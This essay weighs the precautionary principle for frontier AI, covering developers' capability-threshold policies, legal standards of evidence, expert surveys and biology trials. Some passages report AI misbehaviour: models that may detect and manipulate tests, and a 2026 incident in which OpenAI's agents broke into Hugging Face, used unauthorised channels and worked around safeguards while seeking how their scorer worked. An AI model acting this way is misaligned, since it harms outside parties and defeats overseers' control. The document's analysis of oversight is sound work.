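*Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, *Reason* magazine's reply to the 2023 letter calling for a pause, cites a record of failed prophecies, including a forecast that 75% of animal species would be extinct before 2000. Such failures are a good reason to discount confident predictions, but they are weaker evidence about human extinction, since no one would be left to record a prediction of it that came true.

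Fuller's answer is more radical. In an essay on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, he criticises the philosopher Nick Bostrom for treating existential risk as a threat instead of an opportunity. Fuller thinks a disaster is much more likely to kill a substantial part of humanity than everyone. That may be right, and the survivors could in principle recover, but the loss would still be far more than a bearable one.

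More also warns of the danger of forgoing advanced AI. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that, in an online debate with Yudkowsky in January 2026, he argued that everyone alive is dying of old age and that advanced AI could help to prevent it. Deaths from ageing are an enormous loss, and a cost-benefit calculation should include them. But they are not ruin in the sense Taleb and colleagues use, because new generations replace the old. Other participants favoured several layers of imperfect safeguards over Yudkowsky's demand for perfect safety. The debate took place before that summer's incidents in which AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems, so it does not show whether those incidents changed anyone's mind.

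The most widely supported answer is to allow exceptions. Thierer accepts precaution for catastrophic dangers, ITIF accepts it for nuclear power, and More gives irreversible effects extra weight. On this view, innovation stays permitted by default for nearly all AI, and critics have to show that frontier models belong with the exceptions. The difficulty is deciding what evidence they may use. If regulators must wait for actual evidence of harm, as Thierer recommended in the dispute over SB 1047, they cannot act against a catastrophe until one has happened. But Thierer accepted limits on autonomous weapons because of what they would do if unrestricted, without requiring a past disaster. By the same reasoning, a trial showing that a model can guide a novice through making a virus should count as evidence before anyone has used the model to make one.

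## The case for precaution triggered by capability thresholds

If a laboratory trial can count as evidence before anyone is harmed, a developer can decide in advance which results will trigger which safeguards. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards before going further. Below the threshold, development continues without a general halt. The approach applies something like strong precaution to one danger at a time, without restricting other development.

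Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. When it announced a rewritten version, Anthropic (2026) described the principle as an if-then commitment, under which the company must introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of ability. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

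### From threat to safeguard

When a company is about to train its largest model, its biologists may disagree about whether the model will help an untrained person make a virus but still be able to agree on what the company should do if it does. They start from a threat, such as somebody using the model to cause an epidemic, and describe the ability that would make the threat serious. This description is the threshold. Anthropic defines it as the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. A trial with novices can test whether the model has reached the threshold. The company also names the safeguards it will need, perhaps filters that block dangerous answers and better protection against theft, and states what it will do if they aren't ready.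 In a strict version, it stops training or withholds the model.

This approach fits Manson's three conditions. The threat is the harm condition, the threshold and test make up the knowledge condition, and the safeguard is the remedy. The difference is that the developer specifies them before the model exists, when less money depends on the choice.

The test needs a safety margin so that it triggers precautions before a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic's 2023 policy set the margin in terms of effective compute, which combines the computing used in training with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units. With the policy's sixfold buffer, the test should trigger precautions at 100. If the company tests again each time effective compute grows fourfold, a model that passes the test just below 100 is next tested just below 400, where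 it triggers precautions while still about a third below the dangerous level. Without the buffer, a model could pass just below 600 and reach nearly 2,400 before its next test. The arithmetic assumes that dangerous ability grows smoothly with effective compute, which is not certain.

Anthropic removed the sixfold buffer in October 2024. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of testing was not mature enough to say how large the buffer should be. From then on, the company had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from a threshold, using informal estimates of how much capability further training would add. This put the burden of proof on the developer, as strong precaution does, but removed a number that outsiders could have checked.

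A test can also miss an ability the model has. Testers may not find the instructions that bring it out, or may not give the model the extra training a determined attacker would. The 2023 policy required testers to spend 1% of the model's computing on this effort. Under the policy that replaced it, they should match what real adversaries would be likely to do. A newer worry is that the model may recognise a test and behave differently. Anthropic concedes this in its current policy, declining to guarantee its defences against sabotage because AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

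Anthropic has had more trouble with results that are neither reassuring nor alarming. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue that the models' risk is low, but the tests are not strong evidence that the risk is high. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out, but the result was ambiguous. By the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity", and it responded by acting as if the model had crossed the threshold. In May 2025 it switched on its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include filters on what users ask and what the model answers.

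That was a sensible use of precaution, and it imposed little burden. As in Kaivanto's calculation, an imprecise test matters much more when the safeguard is a long halt than when it is easy to adopt. A developer can treat every doubtful result as crossing the threshold if the consequence is adding filters, but probably not if it is a year without new models.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The most demanding threshold in Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, concerns AI that automates research. Anthropic says it has met this threshold.

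The threat is that AI systems that do AI research will produce better AI systems, which will do the research even faster. All the other dangers could then arrive before anyone has time to prepare. The systems could also influence how the company trains and tests their successors.

Anthropic counts the threshold as met in either of two cases. One is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress that meets the following conditions:

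- the company observes or expects progress at double the normal rate, compared both with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without it;
- the automation of research could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling;
- if the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by nine, a year at double the rate multiplies it by 81. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because twice the work does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

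No single test can measure this. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, checked the claim with access to the unredacted report. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. In the policy's example, that would mean 76-fold progress in a year, compared with 81-fold at a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

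A separate METR study looked at Anthropic in October. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best estimate was that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, the loop in which AI builds better AI.) METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own models. We can't tell from this estimate whether the company has crossed the threshold, because the plausible range extends from well below it to well above it. A more precise threshold would not have helped.

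On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had concluded that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

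Counting an expected doubling serves the same purpose as the old safety margin. Benchmark scores show a faster trend only after the research behind it has taken place, and in a filing of 2 November Anthropic admitted that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and Zinner notes that this included forecasts for future models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors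 how to go faster. The same tradeoff will arise at every threshold where the evidence of danger also shows others how to reproduce the capability.

The safeguards come in two lists. Anthropic promises to carry out its own list whatever its competitors do:

- ambitious research into protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers;
- an "eyes on everything" system that logs all critical development work and uses AI to search the logs for threats from people and from AI systems;
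- systematic tests of whether Claude pursues the goals it should;
- an internal team that finds ways round its filters better than the outsiders it pays to look for them;
- published risk reports on all of this, with at least one external reviewer.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* already reports one item complete, an automated system for attacking the company's own biological weapons filters. Anthropic compared the system with outside bounty programmes that ran from April to September 2026, and judged the goal met on 6 October, almost three months before the target date.

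The other list contains what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should do. At this threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that neither a team backed by a leading state nor malicious employees with the most access could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, and that its models have not acquired dangerous goals. The argument should allow for the possibility that AI systems have tampered with the evidence. Security should be roughly at Security Level 4 on a scale from the research institute RAND, strong enough to resist theft by state-backed attackers. Anthropic recommends these measures but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

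### What would make Anthropic stop

The 2023 policy was stricter on paper. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) later summarised it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. If the safeguards for the next level were not ready, the company would pause. The policy made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened this exception to let the company lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, made this dependence on competitors the normal case.

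| | 2023 policy | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a delay | Safeguards for the next level are not ready | Anthropic has a clear lead, or its competitors have strong safeguards | The same, with a statement that Anthropic may also pause in other cases |
| Way out | An extreme emergency caused by a reckless competitor | Losing the lead, or competitors without strong safeguards | The same |
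| Threshold for automated research | None until October 2024 | Two years of 2018–2024 progress in one | Double the normal rate, plausibly because of AI, and likely to accelerate |

Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has developed or is about to develop a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It must then wait until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can already make that argument. It must then match their safeguards before continuing.

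Neither situation covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which many people would consider the most dangerous case. Both also depend on knowing what competitors have in their laboratories, and Anthropic concedes that it will often have to guess. The company promises to "strongly consider" a pause in other cases, but keeps the decision for itself. Amodei did delay the development of new models by six weeks late in 2026, with a review in January, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*.

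Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, make "the ultimate determination" about whether a risk assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. The board and the trust must approve a risk report only when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. An outside review is compulsory when a report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to demand an outside review.

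Anthropic's main reason for the change is that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace. It also argues that the ambiguous test results made a weak case for asking governments to act, and that Washington had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some later safeguards may also be beyond any single company, and RAND considers its highest level of security "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the old promise by defining the later levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the promise's purpose.

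Many critics saw the update as a broken promise. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces Nathan Calvin's list of complaints, one of which is that Anthropic abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give assurance about the risk. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust* asks how far Anthropic had benefited from people who relied on the earlier commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the update, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. Both sides have a point, since Williams and Freund confirm that the exception existed but think Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and did not correct it.

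Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but changed their minds. They saw three options for a company that had fallen short of its own safeguards. It could pause and fall behind. It could use the exception, which would reward it for arguing that its model added little risk even when that was untrue. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about the risks. They preferred openness to a promise that the company would probably not have kept. They also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so might have meant a pause.

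Anthropic's November 2026 announcement partly supports this. The company declared during a share sale that it had met its most serious threshold, on evidence that outsiders could not have forced it to accept. But the declaration mostly committed it to work it was already planning. Developers will probably be honest about reaching a threshold that requires little change from them, but for the same reason the threshold will not stop much.

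Williams and Freund were also concerned that Anthropic still sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and chooses what to redact. They thought it could have promised a minimum budget for safety work, or required the board's approval for the most capable models, without giving up much. They worried that other companies might copy the weaker promises but not the risk reports.

A related objection is that a developer can move a threshold as its models approach it. Until February 2026, Anthropic's next threshold for AI research was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Reaching it would have required the company to show in writing that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 dropped that requirement and replaced the threshold with a much higher one, a doubling of the pace of progress. In May 2025, the month it switched on the ASL-3 protections,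 Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers those protections had to stop. It redefined the research threshold again in July 2026, a month before publishing a report that found the threshold had not been reached. Under the July text, AI could be speeding up research dramatically without crossing the threshold if other causes were slowing progress by as much.

Anthropic gave a reason each time. It argued that a biological attack was more likely to come from users who had bypassed the filters than from a stolen model, and that few employees could steal one. It said the research threshold, meant to mark the start of runaway improvement, had "proven difficult to operationalize". These reasons are plausible, and a policy written in 2023 was bound to need correcting. But a company that revises a threshold shortly before it would apply can't easily show that the reason came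 before the decision to revise it. Requiring an outside body to approve changes would help. At present the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

### OpenAI's Critical level and DeepMind's alerts

OpenAI kept a more literal form of the rule in its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025. The framework sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, Critical means that the model could find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or could plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general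 goal. OpenAI had not yet worked out which safeguards such a model would need, and committed to halting further development until it had.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach that level. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity, and stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the designation in *Path to Astra* on 1 September and began releasing the model to selected customers two days later. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would have the model's full abilities.

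The highest level in the framework led to a restricted release instead of a long halt. That is consistent with the rule if the safeguards were good enough, but OpenAI's own leaders judged whether they were, with advice from an internal safety group. The 2025 framework also allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, an exception similar to the one in Anthropic's second version.

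Google DeepMind places more weight on the safety margin. Its *Frontier Safety Framework*, revised in September 2025, defines "critical capability levels" and sets alert thresholds below them. Google reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for one of the cyberattack capability levels. A later version might therefore reach the level itself within months, and the alert gave the company time to test more often and prepare safeguards. Before releasing a model that has reached a critical level, DeepMind must prepare a safety case for internal review. The 2025 revision extended such reviews to large-scale internal use of models that can automate AI research. In an earlier version, DeepMind had warned that its adherence might depend on whether other developers adopted similar rules.

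All three companies therefore make their strictest promises conditional on what other developers do, and each judges for itself whether the conditions hold. Amodei seems to accept that these voluntary frameworks, which rely on developers' willingness to act, are not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong.

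### Building the capacity to act later

In *Radical Optionality*, the legal scholars Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock propose that governments prepare to regulate transformative AI but wait until they know more to decide what to require and how strictly. They use "transformative AI" to mean AI that could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They assume that it may arrive within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and that nobody knows the best way to govern it. They also think that competent institutions take years to build, so a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will act too late.

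They reject leaving safety to the market, because companies under competitive pressure will spend too little on it. They also reject the precautionary principle, partly because strict rules might drive developers abroad and delay benefits. Their more basic objection is that precaution gives little guidance on what to regulate, because it starts from "uncertainty about the very risks it seeks to address". This is a fair criticism of a general appeal to caution, but it applies less well to capability thresholds, which specify the ability that matters and the measure that should follow.

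Instead, Winter and Bullock would have governments:

- require frontier developers to report on their models, and protect employees who disclose dangers;
- share information about abilities and risks with close allies;
- write legal definitions that officials can update faster than a statute;
- build the means to test models before release, through both voluntary and compulsory schemes;
- publish voluntary standards for protecting models from theft.

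They expect these measures to place a negligible burden on companies, with taxpayers covering most of the expense. The reasoning resembles Arrow and Fisher's argument for preserving a wilderness, except that the option society keeps open is the ability to regulate well. People who want a halt and people who want no new rules could both support most of these measures, and nearly all of them would count as cost-effective precaution under the Rio text.

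This approach is weakest when governments must decide whether to regulate. Winter and Bullock want them to do so "when and if it becomes clear that regulation is needed", but Anthropic's trouble with its biology tests suggests that it may never become clear. Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would prompt governments to act, but by its own account, official action on safety moved slowly even as its models became much more capable. Without an agreed trigger, even a government with excellent inspectors could keep collecting reports while the evidence on each new model remained ambiguous.

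The companies' frameworks have the opposite weakness, since they set triggers but have no independent party to judge whether those triggers have been met. Reporting requirements would help. METR saw the private evidence about Anthropic's acceleration because Anthropic invited it in, and it could publish only what Anthropic allowed. An official body with a legal right to the same data could check a forecast without revealing it to competitors. If that body could also make a developer wait for its verdict, the burden would no longer be negligible, and Winter and Bullock would have to defend it as a precaution.

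## Does the evidence of catastrophic AI risk justify precaution?

A company that writes its own capability thresholds also decides how much evidence counts as reaching them. Judges and officials have had to decide how much evidence justifies precaution against other dangers, such as seabed mining and antibiotics in animal feed. Their decisions provide an outside standard for AI.

### How much evidence the law requires

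The most permissive test comes from *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion by a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The judges held that governments sponsoring companies that explore for minerals beneath international waters must take precautions when the scientific evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". A government that disregarded those indications would fail in its duty of due diligence, which requires a proper effort, not a guarantee that no damage occurs. Riskier activities call for more effort. The judges did not define "plausible" or ask anyone to estimate a probability.

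In 1998 the Council of the EU banned four antibiotics from animal feed, fearing that bacteria in livestock would become resistant and pass the resistance on to people. Two manufacturers, Pfizer and Alpharma, sued. The EU's own scientific committee had found that Pfizer's product posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had already banned it, but the Court of First Instance upheld the EU ban in September 2002.

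Olivier Segnana's *The Precautionary Principle* (2002), a commentary on the two judgments, explains the reasoning. Authorities do not have to prove that a risk is real, but they may not act on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk", meaning conjecture that nobody has scientifically verified. They must first obtain a scientific assessment of how probable and how serious the harm is, as thorough as the circumstances allow, from independent experts who are open about their reasons. They may reach a different conclusion from these advisers, as the Council did, if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality.

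The European Commission's 2000 guidelines require a preliminary scientific evaluation to show "reasonable grounds for concern" before officials invoke the precautionary principle. Officials may then act even if nobody has demonstrated cause and effect or calculated the probability of harm. They should also take account of a minority of scientists if it is credible and reputable. The Commission left the choice of response open, and officials may legitimately fund research, inform the public or even deliberately decide to do nothing.

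### From expert alarm to a duty to regulate

Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden, law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, apply this body of law to human extinction in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They argue that governments already have a legal duty to regulate AI to guard against that danger, although no treaty mentions it. In their view, the alarm among many leading experts shows that there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, and the experts' disagreement about how likely it is is the kind of uncertainty that may not be used to justify delay. They compare the situation with the climate negotiations of 1991, when Vanuatu's ambassador said "The proof, we fear, will kill us" in arguing that small island states could not wait for conclusive evidence.

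The island states, however, could point to well-understood physics. Carbon dioxide traps heat, and water expands as it warms. Alarm about AI may also rest on good reasons, but a court would want to examine those reasons, not just count the people who are alarmed. The Commission's guidelines quote a ruling by the World Trade Organization's appeal judges that divergent views can indicate scientific uncertainty when they come from qualified scientists "who have investigated the particular issue at hand". Someone who has spent a career improving translation software is a qualified scientist, but may never have investigated whether AI could cause human extinction.

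The argument also requires the principle to apply beyond the environment. In support, Druzin and his colleagues cite treaties on chemicals, trade rules on food safety, the EU courts' extension of precaution to health and consumer safety, and the Rio Declaration's placing of human beings at the centre of its concerns. In their footnotes, they also cite substantial opposition. Arie Trouwborst concluded in 2007 that general international law confines the principle to the environment, and the WTO's appeal judges wrote in 1998 that, outside environmental law, it still awaited authoritative formulation. Even for the environment, ITLOS saw only a trend towards customary law, the rules that bind states because states consistently treat them as binding. A model that could help somebody start an epidemic therefore falls under the principle fairly easily within the EU, but applying the principle to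 it elsewhere is a proposal about how the law should develop.

The claim that precaution permits governments to act has better support than the claim that it obliges them to. Permission is still useful, since a country that restricted imported AI models could defend itself against a trade complaint by relying on respected scientists who are in the minority. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* bases the obligation partly on the seabed opinion and on *Tătar v. Romania*, in which the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to assess an industrial risk properly. But the seabed duty came from a treaty about sponsored contractors, and nothing comparable exists for AI. *Tătar* concerned a gold-processing plant that had already spilled cyanide.

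That is why the right to life matters so much to the argument. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, stated in 2019 that governments must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, even if nobody dies. The committee counts diseases among these threats, so they need not come from human beings. Governments must also regulate private companies and prevent harm that starts on their territory and kills people abroad.

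This is the most promising part of the case, though it has gaps. The committee endorsed a precautionary approach only for environmental damage and climate change. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, which Druzin and his colleagues cite, it considered a danger from rising seas 10 to 15 years away, but the majority found that Australia had violated the islanders' rights to home life and culture, not their right to life. Enforcement would be hardest where most frontier developers are. China has not ratified the treaty, and the United States has not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the committee. Druzin and his colleagues reply that the right to life is customary law and binds every state. That may be correct, but it does not give anyone a tribunal to go to.

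They also suggest that governments keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand their potential adverse effects. That goes well beyond due diligence and comes close to super-strong precaution. They concede that reversing the burden of proof does not have enough international support. If plausible indications of a risk do create a duty, it is more likely to be a duty to investigate, supervise and cooperate with other governments than to ban.

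### What the surveys measured

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* opens by reporting that over a third of AI researchers surveyed in 2022 thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and that these respondents put the odds of extinction at 10% or higher. This seems to merge two surveys of different people. Michael and colleagues asked researchers who work on language technology whether such a catastrophe was plausible, but did not ask for odds. The 10% figure matches a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that questioned authors from two machine-learning conferences.

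AI Impacts repeated its survey on a larger scale in 2023. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on short-range questions) spent months trying to persuade one another.

| Survey | Who answered | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | 327 language-technology researchers | Whether an AI catastrophe as bad as nuclear war is plausible this century | 36% agreed |
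| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 machine-learning researchers | Chance that advanced AI turns out extremely badly, for example in extinction | Median 5%; 48% said at least 10% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Several versions of the same question | Medians of 5% or 10%; between 38% and 51% said at least 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | 169 forecasters and specialists | Chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% for superforecasters, 3% for AI specialists |

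These numbers are weak evidence of the size of the risk. Only about one in six of the researchers whom AI Impacts approached replied in each year, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. The answers also change a great deal with small changes in wording. In 2023 the researchers forecast that machines would be able to do every task better than people by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116, although occupations are made up of tasks. Researchers whose forecasts of AI's timing differ by 69 years depending on the wording are unlikely to have a precise idea of its chance of ending humanity. In the tournament, months of argument with money at stake did little to close the eightfold gap between the two groups.

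The surveys are better evidence that the worry is not a fringe opinion, which is roughly what the Commission's rule on credible minorities requires. Even the lowest figure in the table, 0.38%, is too high for people who want AI to meet the safety standards of other industries. Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, it is about one in 20,000 a year, some 5,000 times the looser of the two limits that Stuart Russell derived from nuclear power.

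An expert's warning is more useful when the expert explains the evidence for it. In February 2026 Russell told a conference in Paris that AI systems were sending up "flashing warning signals", The Straits Times reported in *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says*. He pointed to the systems' performance in tests and to agents escaping, or plotting to escape, human control, which are claims other researchers can check.

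### Written tests and a laboratory trial

Biology has the most developed tests, and their results conflict. The Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio and its partners published in 2025, has 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, scored 44% and beat 94% of the experts it was compared with, so on paper it already gave better advice than most specialists.

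However, novices may lack laboratory skill rather than advice. Some of the biologists who advised the company about to train its largest model thought so, and a randomised trial has now tested the idea. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), researchers assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models or with the internet alone. Over the summer of 2025, the participants attempted harmless tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic code.

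About 5% of people with AI and about 7% of those without it completed the core sequence of tasks, which was the main measure. Chance easily explains this difference. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. When growing cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI hindered people, to 2.62.

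This trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 could not turn an ordinary person into a capable virologist, but poor evidence that they gave no help. Only four or five people in each group finished the sequence, so the trial had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate. The participants were also beginners, whereas Anthropic's threshold concerns people with a basic technical background, who might benefit more from the same advice. Developers have since released several generations of stronger models. The trial should lower a regulator's estimate of the danger, but it cannot show that current models are safe.

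The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing to the scientific assessment that the EU court demanded. More than 100 experts wrote it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advisers nominated by over 30 governments. The 2026 edition, published in February, notes that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. It finds that current systems lack the abilities needed to cause a loss of control but are improving in relevant ones, such as working for long periods without supervision. It also says that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

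The report assesses the evidence but does not recommend particular policies. This fits the *Pfizer* ruling, under which scientists describe a risk and elected or accountable officials decide whether society should accept it. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may adopt measures that prove useless, while those that wait for better evidence may act too late. Kaivanto's two kinds of mistake are a more formal version of this problem.

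### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, five months after that report, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, the models communicated through unauthorised channels and worked around their developers' safeguards. METR's investigation, published in August, found that hundreds of agents took part. It concluded that they seemed mainly to be looking for information about how the evaluation's scorer worked.

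Unlike the other evidence, which consists of forecasts and test scores, the breach was a real intrusion into an outside company that nobody had ordered. A government that now restricted AI agents with strong hacking skills would not be relying on a purely hypothetical risk. Thierer's demand for actual evidence of harm is also much easier to meet for cyberattacks than it was in 2024, when he opposed SB 1047.

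The breach shows that a developer can lose control of a group of agents for a time, which supports precautions such as stronger isolation and outside monitoring. It does not show that the agents wanted lasting power or could have kept it. OpenAI had set them a hacking task, so the only surprise was where they used the skill, and their aim of gaining access to a scoring system was narrow.

### The sceptics' case

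In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against relying on estimates of extinction risk. They consider three ways to arrive at a probability. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do, but there are no past cases of AI destroying a species like ours. The second is to calculate it from well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroid strikes, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgement, but nobody can check whether a forecaster's judgement is sound on events this rare, because someone who consistently overstated tiny risks would look almost as accurate as someone who did not.

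*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes a model's ability from its power. A model may score well in a test, but harm depends on what people connect it to, how quickly organisations adopt it and whether existing defences hold. Most opportunities to prevent harm therefore come after a model leaves the laboratory. The paper recommends resilience, meaning stronger defences that work whatever the source of an attack, such as software security and disease monitoring. On this reading, the Hugging Face breach was a failure of ordinary security and calls for better security.

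Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute criticise another part of the evidence in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which examines studies of "scheming", where an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They compare these studies with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language, when researchers relied on striking anecdotes and read human intentions into behaviour that had simpler explanations. They argue that many studies of scheming lack proper control conditions and describe models in terms that assume what the researchers set out to show.

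These are strong criticisms of the numbers and of some experiments, but they weaken the legal trigger for precaution much less, because none of the three standards requires a reliable probability for action. The EU court expects scientists to assess the probability of harm, but it lets authorities act when a full assessment is impossible. The seabed judges required precaution where the evidence was insufficient, and under the Commission's guidelines, the lack of a quantified risk does not justify inaction. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest against arguments that depend on particular figures, such as a 10% chance of extinction. Their resilience programme consists largely of measures that weak precaution would recommend, since better defences are worth having even if the worst fears are wrong. They disagree with advocates of precaution about whether to restrict the models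 themselves.

Other sceptics want regulators to wait. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who would postpone any regulation aimed at extinction "to a time when regulators would enjoy greater knowledge". The Rio text rules out this argument if lack of knowledge is the only reason for waiting. McGinnis also argues that regulation would delay benefits that are certain to be large. The Rio text allows that objection, because a measure whose harms outweigh its benefits is not cost-effective. But the objection has to be made against a particular measure, and it is much stronger against a long halt than against a rule that developers must report serious incidents.

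### Serious harm and extinction

Much of the dispute comes from treating "catastrophic risk" as a single thing. The *Pfizer* case shows how a court might separate the dangers. When the Council banned an antibiotic used in animals, Danish doctors were not yet treating human infections with that class of drugs, so the final harm could not yet have occurred in Denmark. The judges accepted the ban because scientists had evidence for the steps leading to that harm, including studies that linked antibiotic use in animals to resistance in people. A government can examine the steps towards an AI disaster in the same way.

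There is evidence for most of the steps that would lead to a major cyberattack. Models can find and exploit software flaws, agents have broken into a real company, and criminals were attacking hospitals long before they had AI. The case for a man-made epidemic is weaker but still substantial. Models know more about practical virology than most specialists do, although the trial found no clear effect on beginners' hands-on work. Neither danger has to be certain to meet the seabed test or the Commission's, and both probably pass the *Pfizer* test too, since the evidence for each rests on measurements that other researchers can check.

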